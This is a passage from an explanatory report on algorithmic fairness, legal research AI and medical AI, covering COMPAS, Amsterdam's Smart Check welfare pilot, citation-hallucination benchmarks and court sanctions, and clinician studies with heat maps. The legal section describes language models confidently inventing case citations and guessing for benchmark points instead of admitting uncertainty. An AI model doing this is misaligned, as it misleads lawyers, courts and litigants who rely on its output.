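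ProPublica's and Northpointe's figures were both correct. In the county's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, so no imperfect score could have passed both their tests. But the gap in false positive rates could have been smaller. If COMPAS had been equally reliable for both groups and had missed the same share of reoffenders in each, the formula implies that the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was almost 2, largely because COMPAS missed a larger share of white reoffenders. Chouldechova also found that the gap persisted among people charged with minor offenses who had short criminal records. Where a high-risk rating brings a harsher penalty, such a gap means that, among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants get more punishment on average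 than white defendants.

The base rates may be wrong. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of police who too readily decide that members of minorities have broken parole. A score can pass either ProPublica's kind of test or Northpointe's and still reproduce the bias in such records.

Chouldechova's result rules out exact equality on all three measures but allows near-equality. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) worked out how much unfairness must remain when a score is calibrated overall, meaning that about 30% of the people given a 30% risk are true cases. They take a weighted sum of a score's miscalibration within groups and the differences in average score between groups, measured separately among true cases and among everyone else. The net total equals the score's mean squared error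 multiplied by the difference between a group's share of the true cases and its share of everyone else. In the example above, that difference is 33 percentage points, because group A accounts for 71% of the faulty applications and 38% of the sound ones.

Halving the squared error therefore halves the total. A fix that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one measure to another, and a fix that reduces accuracy adds to the total. Elzayn and Goldin found this pattern in benchmark data, where many fairness corrections mostly exchanged one kind of unfairness for another. This supports the case for better engineering, because a more accurate score is less unfair overall, even if it can't be perfectly fair. Hiding group differences from the software, by contrast, can make its predictions much worse. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), when base rates differ, removing every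 trace of group membership from the data, both overall and within each outcome, leaves nothing useful for prediction.

Other researchers have looked for ways around the conflict. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) requires only calibrated scores and equal error rates in the yes-or-no decisions based on them. This is possible, but a flag will then be less reliable for one group. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the assumption that base rates are fixed, since people may change their behaviour in response to the consequences of a classification. In that model, all the measures can be equal. But if obeying the rules is consistently harder for one group, this requires different rewards or penalties for the two groups, which many people would call unfair in itself.

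Mathematics can't settle which measure to prefer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says the choice depends on the decision being made. Equal false positive rates matter most for detention, where an error locks up someone who would not have offended. Equal false negative rates may matter more for a screening test that only triggers a second look. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as the test of fairness at all. It notes that in criminal justice, base rates differ far more between men and women than between any racial groups. Equalizing false positive rates between the sexes would therefore mean wrongly flagging more women or missing more men who go on to offend.

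### Smart Check in design and testing

Amsterdam's officials had to make this choice for a model that would affect real people. They began designing it in 2019, the year a scandal broke over the national government's use of an algorithm to look for fraud in child care benefits. National officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the government resigned over it in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to do better, and according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), it aimed to keep vulnerable people from going into debt because they had received benefits they would later have to repay.

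In Amsterdam, caseworkers read every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and sometimes visit homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city hoped that a model called Smart Check would take over the first reading, send fewer people to the investigators and pick out more of the applications that contained errors. Trouw, a Dutch newspaper, investigated the project with MIT Technology Review and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The Pulitzer Center also published MIT Technology Review's account as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

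Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model whose scores people can trace to the inputs. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

Officials decided that each group should bear an equal burden of needless investigations. They measured this burden as the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flags, which Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* calls the false positive share. The false positive rate is the share wrongly flagged among only those applicants who should not be flagged. In the example of the two groups, the false positive rates are 20% and 5%, but the false positive shares are 10% and 4%.

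Lighthouse's figures for the first version of the model show how much depends on this choice.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on most of these measures, but flags against Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in the data counted as worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. Because these base rates differed, the measures were bound to conflict.

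The city tested this version in 2022 on recent applications, and investigators checked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, who made the opposite errors, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

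To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others. Among applications worth investigating, they gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western one. Among sound applications, they did the reverse. This weakened the link between nationality and error in the data, and the retrained model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants about equally often. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

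But the correction widened other gaps. According to Lighthouse, the groups now differed more in the share of flags that were wrong. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants also grew, and the city had not checked for bias against parents.

Rebalanced data can also make a model look fairer than it is. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a hiring study in which Sariola and colleagues resampled the data until the groups had equal base rates. The usual measures then suggested parity, but audit-study data still showed a disparity of about 10%.

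### The clients' council and the live pilot

In late 2021 the city presented Smart Check to its Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. Its members objected to treating age as a sign of fraud, among other things, and the developers removed age and several other variables. In March 2022 the council still advised the city to stop the project, because it believed the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. The members wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, which made using an algorithm disproportionate. They also complained that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control, according to the project account on openresearch.amsterdam. The city went ahead with the project, which its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte had approved.

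Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that reweighting by nationality might make the model fair to migrants as a whole but leave it unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postal codes. Such biases, he said, would be hard to detect. Chouldechova had given the same warning about COMPAS in 2016, that error rates can be equal overall but unequal within smaller groups.

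The pilot ran for a few months in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 live applications. The model flagged more people than the city had intended and, according to Lighthouse's analysis, was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

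Lighthouse could explain why too many people were flagged, but not why the bias reversed. More than half the training cases had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people, so the cut-off was probably too low for live use. Raising it would have solved that problem. The bias may have reversed because the reweighting corrected for a pattern in old investigations that the new applications did not share.

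Chance is another possible explanation. If 800 women and 800 men applied and the model wrongly flagged a tenth of them, a 22% difference would mean 88 women and 72 men. A gap of that size would arise by chance nearly one time in five. The city's final evaluation found the bias analysis inconclusive, openresearch.amsterdam reports. It also found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produce fewer false positives, which contradicts Lighthouse's findings. Neither comparison is very reliable, because according to Lighthouse the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city couldn't compare them side by side.

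The project's staff wanted about another year to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It had once projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

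The precautions did limit the damage. Amsterdam found the problem after about 1,600 applications, whereas the child care affair went on for six years. Rotterdam and the French benefits agency had told Lighthouse that they never tested their fraud models for bias in this way. That is an argument for requiring bias tests by law, as New York City does for hiring software.

Openness helped outsiders more than it helped the people in charge. The city gave Lighthouse the model's code and ran the journalists' tests on personal data that it could not legally share, although the city failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results. But city council members learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. The Algorithm Register's public entry for Smart Check, *Researchworthiness*, was last changed in September 2025 and lists the model as out of use. It gives no results from the pilot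 but still includes claims that the model treats most groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff do.

Better safeguards might not have won over the people affected either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study of benefit recipients in which a hypothetical right of appeal increased their trust in AI only slightly.

Stopping Smart Check did not make the process fair, because applications went back to caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the journalists that this was "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct. By June 2025 the city had postponed a promised report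 on the caseworkers' bias several times.

Anke van der Vliet, who sat on the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and added that the council had always said so. She and other advocates thought the city should have worked on the problems recipients complained of, such as benefits that lag behind the cost of living. De Zwart suggested using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied for it. Anyone it flagged by mistake would get an unnecessary letter instead of being investigated.

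## Legal research tools and invented citations

Unlike the hospital and welfare programs, which produced scores, language models produce text, and they sometimes state falsehoods as fact, which researchers call hallucination. Lawyers learned about this in 2023, when a New York lawyer faced sanctions over a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Legal research is a good area to look for a fix because anyone with the right database can check whether a cited case exists, and judges often write public decisions when they catch a fake one.

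### Why language models make things up

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at OpenAI, traces the problem to two stages of training. In the first, a developer fits the model to the patterns in an enormous body of text. Spelling follows patterns that recur in millions of documents, so models seldom misspell a word. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has rarely or never come across the date can produce a plausible one but can't work out the right one. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three tries.

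They also prove a lower limit on such errors. Any model that assigns probabilities to sentences can be used as a true-or-false test, by counting a sentence as true if the model gives it a probability above some cut-off. The model's rate of false statements must be at least about twice the rate at which this test errs on an even mix of true and false sentences. Where nothing in the training text separates true from false, the test will often err, and so will the model. This gives a simple estimate for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. Legal citations are similar, because a model easily learns their standard form but can't deduce their volume and page numbers.

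In the second stage, developers train the model further, partly to remove such errors. But they compare models using tests that mostly give one point for a right answer and no points for any other response, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

Suppose two models can each correctly answer 70 out of 100 questions. The first leaves the remaining 30 blank, while the second guesses and gets 6 of them right. Ordinary scoring puts the second model ahead by 76 to 70, even though it also gave 24 wrong answers.

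Kalai and colleagues would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If t is 75%, the penalty is 3 points. At 60% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. At 80% confidence, it is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. In the 100-question example, the guesser's score falls to 76 − 72 = 4, while the cautious model still scores 70.

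This engineering fix is cheap, but a company that adopts it alone may rank lower on the best-known tests. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the people who run those tests to change the scoring rather than add more specialized tests of hallucination. The fix also depends on whether the model can roughly estimate how likely it is to be right. And it doesn't supply the missing answer, so a lawyer told "I don't know" still has to find the case.

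### Retrieval and the Stanford test

Retrieval-augmented generation is meant to supply the model with text that contains the answer. If a user asks when the US Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, an ordinary model relies on what it learned in training. A retrieval tool first searches a legal database for the case and adds the text it finds to the question. The model then writes its answer from that text.

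Legal publishers marketed retrieval as a cure for hallucinations. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the research service Westlaw, said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested such claims in the spring of 2024 in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly in advance, so that nobody could accuse them of choosing the ones the products got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exams, 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

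People with legal expertise graded each answer on whether it was correct and whether the cited sources supported it. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. They counted an answer as incomplete if the tool refused to respond or cited nothing for its main points. The last column below excludes incomplete answers.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
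|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without retrieval. But Ask Practical Law matched Lexis+'s hallucination rate only because it so rarely gave a complete answer, and nearly half of its complete answers were wrong.

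Few of the errors were as crude as those in *Mata*. In one exchange, Lexis+ cited a real case as a notable opinion by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. Another judge had written the opinion, and the search had probably picked it up because the plaintiff's name was William Luther. The link worked, so the citation was "hallucination-free" in the narrow sense that LexisNexis seems to have meant. Westlaw's tool produced the claim that Nebraska's highest court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court, which no state court can do. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) calls invented cases the simplest failure and argues that tests should check whether each authority supports the claim it is cited for. Magesh and colleagues thought the subtler errors were potentially more dangerous, because a lawyer has to read the cited case to notice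 them.

Better searching would have prevented only some of these mistakes. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+, but only 20% of those from Westlaw. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations. Often the model had the right document but misread it.

The first version of the study was fairly criticized for testing only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law, which searches a collection of how-to guides, and not the company's main research tool. Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to that tool but granted it after publication. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that the main tool hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of Lexis+. LexisNexis released a new version of its product and explained that it promised "not perfection", only that the linked citations were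 real. Magesh and colleagues concede that they chose hard questions, which may not be typical of what lawyers ask. Their rates are therefore a poor guide to how often the tools hallucinate in everyday use, though they are enough to refute the companies' advertising.

### Tests of newer tools and models

The products in the Stanford study are now out of date, but newer ones still make mistakes. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) describes an April 2026 federal appeals court ruling, *U.S. v. Farris*, in which the judges found errors in a brief prepared, apparently after August 2025, with Westlaw's CoCounsel. We can't calculate an error rate from one brief, and the largest publishers have not always helped outsiders to measure one. When Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, compared legal research tools in October 2025, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and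 a third big vendor, vLex, withdrew before the results came out.

Vals AI tested three smaller legal products and ChatGPT on 210 questions, along with lawyers who worked without AI. According to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), the AI products scored between 79% and 81% for accuracy and the lawyers 71%. A tool that is wrong a fifth of the time may therefore be more accurate than the lawyer it assists. The lawyers, who took about 23 minutes per question, did better on roughly a third of the question types, such as those that required reconciling conflicting authorities.

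*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) set a stricter test. Practicing attorneys wrote 413 questions and listed everything a correct answer must contain. An answer passes only if it includes every item and its citations check out. Thirteen models released between February and June 2026 worked as agents, searching the web and a database of court opinions. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9% of the questions. It earned 85.4% of the available partial credit, so most of its failures were answers with something important missing. Without search tools, it passed on only 8.7%, compared with 12.6% for the weakest model with tools.

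By November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) leaderboard with 55.8%, compared with 43.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, a gain of 12 percentage points in about half a year. But newer models did not always do better. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 39.4% of the questions, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had passed 48.1%.

An answer can fail this test by omitting an exception, even if everything it states is true. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* counts false statements directly. Models carry out 120 legal tasks, such as reviewing a company's contracts before a takeover, and a panel of other AI models grades the finished documents. The benchmark also compares each document with the files the model received. A hallucination is material if it would mislead a reader on a point of substance. The scores below are for each model's highest effort setting.

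| Model | Released (2026) | Material hallucinations per task | Required items present | Tasks passed in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (OpenAI) | November | 0.03 | 94.4% | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November | 0.06 | 93.8% | 15.0% |
| Qwen4 Max (Alibaba) | November | 0.36 | 91.2% | 9.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November | 0.75 | 91.0% | 7.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September | 0.03 | 90.6% | 8.6% |
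| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | September | 1.68 | 96.0% | 8.9% |

The best models now make a serious false statement about once in 30 tasks, which supports the case for engineering fixes. But Claude Fable 5.2 made more than ten times as many as GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in the same month. Muse Spark 1.3 covered more of the required items than any other model in the table and also hallucinated the most. Neither release date nor general ability explains these differences, so they probably come from how each company trains its models, and perhaps from how much it rewards them for leaving out claims they can't support. Rewarding such omissions might also explain why GPT-6 Astra does poorly on the research questions but hallucinates so little here, although this is a guess and the two tests involve different tasks.

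### A trial with law students

These tests mostly measure what a model does alone, but a lawyer can correct its output. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026; first reported in 2025) describes a randomized trial with 127 law students in Minnesota and Michigan. Each student completed two assignments without AI, two with Vincent AI, vLex's retrieval tool, and two with o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. The vendors gave the students free access, but two law firms and the two law schools funded the trial.

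LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) reports that both tools improved the quality of the work on four of the six assignments, by 10% to 28% with o1-preview and by 8% to 15% with Vincent. The students also took less time on five of the six, by 12% to 28% with o1-preview and by 14% to 37% with Vincent. Most of the improvement in quality was in clarity, organization and professionalism, though o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis on three assignments. The evidence on whether either tool made the work more accurate was mixed.

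Students completed around 250 assignments with each tool, and the graders found only 11 hallucinations in the work done with o1-preview and 3 in the work done with Vincent. If the two tools were equally prone to error, 14 hallucinations would split at least that unevenly about 6% of the time, so the difference is suggestive but not certain. According to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), hallucinations were about as common in work done with Vincent as in work done without AI.

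In an earlier trial, students given GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*). A rough comparison suggests that the newer products improved quality as well as speed. In the later trial, though, work done with the model that helped most with analysis also contained more invented material than work done with the tool that looked things up.

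### Fewer errors per answer, more errors in total

Even if AI tools invent a much smaller share of citations, the total number of invented citations may not fall, because people may also draft more documents with AI or include more citations in each one. If the share falls by three quarters while the number of citations grows fourfold, judges and opposing lawyers will have as many fakes to deal with as before.

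Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They gave every model the same 92 requests for legal documents and looked up the more than 8,000 citations the models produced. GPT-3.5 models invented around 25% of their citations, and a GPT-4o model from mid-2024 invented 1.23%. The rate then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These figures cover only the plainest errors, such as a case that doesn't exist or a real volume and page number attached to the wrong case name.

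Even a low rate of fake citations adds up over a brief. If each citation has an independent 1.23% chance of being fake, a brief with ten citations has about a 12% chance of containing at least one fake. At 6.57% per citation, the chance is about 49%. Newer models also put more citations in each document and draw on less famous cases, which take longer to check.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, keeps a public list of court decisions that deal with hallucinated material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the list had 712 entries by late December 2025, about 90% of them decided that year. The legal software company Vaquill AI (2026) reported 2,184 entries by October 10, 2026. The list therefore grew by roughly 155 entries a month in 2026, compared with about 53 decisions a month in 2025.

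More people are using models, and judges and opponents have learned to look for fakes, so this increase doesn't mean that models got worse. Some of the new entries may be older decisions that Charlotin found late. Courts also take months to rule, so a decision from 2026 may concern a brief written with a model from 2025. Nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI, so we can't calculate a rate. *AI Hallucination Cases* leaves out mere allegations, with a few exceptions, and does not try to track every fake citation, so the true total must be higher. Still, the list contradicts the hope that better models would soon make the problem go away.

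Invented citations can harm people who never used the software. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that Linda Kevins, a New York judge, complained in January 2026 that fake citations waste the court's and the other side's time and money. People who represent themselves have the most to gain from a free drafting tool, but they often don't know that it can invent cases and can't afford the databases they would need to check.

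### Sanctions and duties to check

The programmer Simon Willison guessed in 2023 that the publicity around *Mata* would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. In a May 2025 post on Charlotin's list, he called that assumption naive. By May 2024, more than 25 federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite such orders, ethics opinions and training courses.

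A disclosure rule is a weak transparency measure here, because the judge learns that a lawyer used AI but someone still has to check whether the cases are real. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a more direct duty in Florida, where a change to the state's court rules requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". American lawyers arguably had to do this already, because professional rules require them to be competent and to supervise work they delegate.

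The penalties vary. AFP describes a case in which a judge fined a lawyer $1,000, sent him on a three-hour course and wrote that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse", but still granted part of the motion. Charlotin told the agency that some lawyers win despite the fake citations because they were right on the merits. Other judges have raised the penalties after finding that lighter ones did not deter anyone. The deterrent effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the lawyers who checked their citations for fear of a fine.

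Software can do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in half of a set of excerpts from old briefs and asked AI agents to find them. An agent using GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, found only 63% of the errors, but only about one in four of its warnings was a false alarm. Errors are presumably rarer in real filings, so a larger share of the warnings would be false, for the same reason that live face-matching cameras produce so many false alerts.

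Part of the difficulty comes from gaps in free access to American case law rather than from AI. The excerpts contained 132 genuine citations that the agents could not look up in CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions. The GPT-5 agent wrongly flagged a quarter of them, and an older Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, flagged two thirds. Canada has a free database with nearly complete coverage of recent decisions, and one Canadian tribunal remarked that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search". Liu and colleagues want the United States to make its case law as easy to access, which would help people without subscriptions as well as the software.

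### Would a slowdown delay the repair?

Unlike face-matching programs and welfare scores, legal research tools run on frontier models or closely related ones, so a slowdown could affect them directly. Opponents of a slowdown can argue that newer models are themselves the engineering fix, because each generation makes fewer mistakes and delaying the next one leaves people with a worse product.

Many of Westlaw's errors in 2024 came from a model misreading the right document, and a more capable model should misread less. Retrieval also helps strong models more than weak ones. In tests by Drozdov and colleagues, search tools raised the pass rate of Claude Opus 4.8 by 34 percentage points, but that of the small GPT-5.4-mini by only 10. If developers had stopped training new models in the spring of 2026, lawyers might have missed much of the 12-point gain made on the same benchmark by November.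 Some clients would have received worse advice as a result.

The argument is weaker for invented material than for incomplete answers. ChatGPT's default models invented citations more often in late 2025 than in mid-2024, and models released in the same month of 2026 differ more than tenfold in how often they hallucinate. A lawyer worried about false statements would gain more by switching to the available model that hallucinates least than by waiting for the next release from a developer whose models hallucinate often. The most direct remedies also work with existing models. Developers can penalize wrong answers in their tests and connect their models to search tools, and courts can open up their records.

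A pause would free some engineers for this work, and the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asked laboratories to spend the time making existing systems more accurate. Whether they would do so is uncertain, since a company that can't release a better model earns less and may have fewer rivals to fear. A slowdown would probably give lawyers and their clients somewhat less accurate answers, mainly because the answers would stay incomplete for longer. It would do less to delay the end of fake citations, which depends at least as much on what developers reward and on whether the person signing the brief has looked up the cases as on better models.

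## Medical AI in use: explanations for doctors and answers for patients

Doctors often can't check an AI system's diagnosis as quickly as a lawyer can look up a cited case, and the patient may need treatment before anyone knows whether the diagnosis was right. Regulators have hoped that doctors could catch bad advice if they saw the reasons for it. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Patients who consult a chatbot on their own have no clinician to review its advice, so they can only hope the model gives the right answer. Researchers have tested both hopes with doctors and patients, and the results have mostly been disappointing.

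### What a heat map shows

In medical AI, an explanation is extra information meant to help the user judge a single output, whereas a company's disclosures about how it built a model concern the whole system. A common kind of explanation for X-rays is a heat map, or saliency map, which colors the parts of the image that supposedly most influenced the output. Other explanations use words, such as a description of a mole's features, or link to medical literature.

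Grad-CAM is a popular way to make a heat map. The neural network turns the X-ray into a stack of coarse grids, each of which records where some learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM works out how much a small change in each grid would raise the score for, say, pneumonia. It then adds the grids together, weighting each by its effect on the score, and stretches the result over the X-ray. The map shows which areas affected the score but not why. A doctor who sees a bright patch over the heart can't tell from the map whether the score rose because the heart was enlarged or because the patient has a pacemaker.

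Some heat maps don't even show which parts of a picture a network relied on. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the numbers a network had learned with random ones, and also trained networks on pictures with random labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a great deal in both cases. Only two of the methods they tested fully passed, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). Many of the others still produced a sensible-looking map of a handwritten zero for a network that could do no better than guess at digits. Adebayo and colleagues compared the methods that failed to edge detection, which traces the outlines in a picture without any trained model.

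Another test is to hide one small patch of an X-ray at a time and measure how much the answer changes. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) ran this test on models that answer questions about X-rays in words. In three versions of a model called MedGemma, the brighter parts of the heat map tended to matter slightly less to the answer, if anything (the correlations ran from −0.05 to −0.17). Another model, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer without the X-ray 99.1% of the time, so a heat map could hardly show which part of the image had produced it. Two simpler programs built only to classify chest X-rays did much better. Their heat maps matched the areas radiologists had outlined more closely than would be expected by chance. How useful a heat map is therefore depends on the model as well as the method.

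### Clinicians with a biased model

Even an accurate heat map protects a patient only if the doctor draws the right conclusion from it. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a randomized study published in JAMA in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, then judged how likely each of three diseases was to be a cause: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

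Each clinician diagnosed two patients without AI, as a baseline, and six with a model's scores for the three diseases. The model was reasonably accurate for three of those six, and the researchers had deliberately biased it for the other three, for instance by making it predict pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians (226), chosen at random, also saw heat maps, and the other 231 saw only the scores. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

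| Model | Change in accuracy, scores only | Change in accuracy, scores and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased models, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a moderate benefit is possible. But even with a 7.2-point gain, the clinicians would have done worse than with no AI.

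The maps correctly showed that the age-based model was using features outside the lungs, such as low bone density, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. To catch the error, a clinician had to notice that the colored areas were in the wrong place and then distrust the score, rather than assume that the model had found something subtle. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

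The experiment was an online survey in which half of the AI-assisted cases used a biased model, presumably a far higher share than doctors see in practice. It therefore measures how much harm a bad prediction can do, but not how often such harm occurs in hospitals.

The same group later tried hiding the predictions most likely to be wrong, an engineering fix that demands less of the doctor. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians similar cases. Where the model would have been wrong about a disease, half the clinicians saw its prediction and the other half saw the message "the model defers to you". The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to identify every wrong prediction, which no real system could do. The table covers only decisions about diseases the model got wrong.

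| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatment not given | Unneeded treatment given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Wrong predictions hidden | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatment, but clinicians still left sick patients untreated more often than they did without AI. They may have taken a missing prediction for a disease as a sign that the patient didn't have it, although they had all confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. Clinicians who had used such tools before regained their usual accuracy, which suggests that training might help. But this group also included more physicians and older clinicians, so experience with the tools may not be the reason.

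### When doctors and models decide together

The pattern also appears outside medicine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI help did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but slightly worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference.

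The outcome depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. In one of the experiments, people could tell fake hotel reviews from real ones 55% of the time, compared with 73% for the AI and 69% for the two together. When the task was to identify birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI at the wrong times.

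Studies of doctors using language models have since found similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a randomized trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI help improved diagnosis, but doctors using the AI showed no clear advantage over the AI alone.

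The newer evidence on explanations is mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies with at least 30 health professionals each. Of the 13 that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one of the better-designed experiments, in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's predictions. When they also saw heat maps, it rose only to 88.5%, which was not a significant gain.

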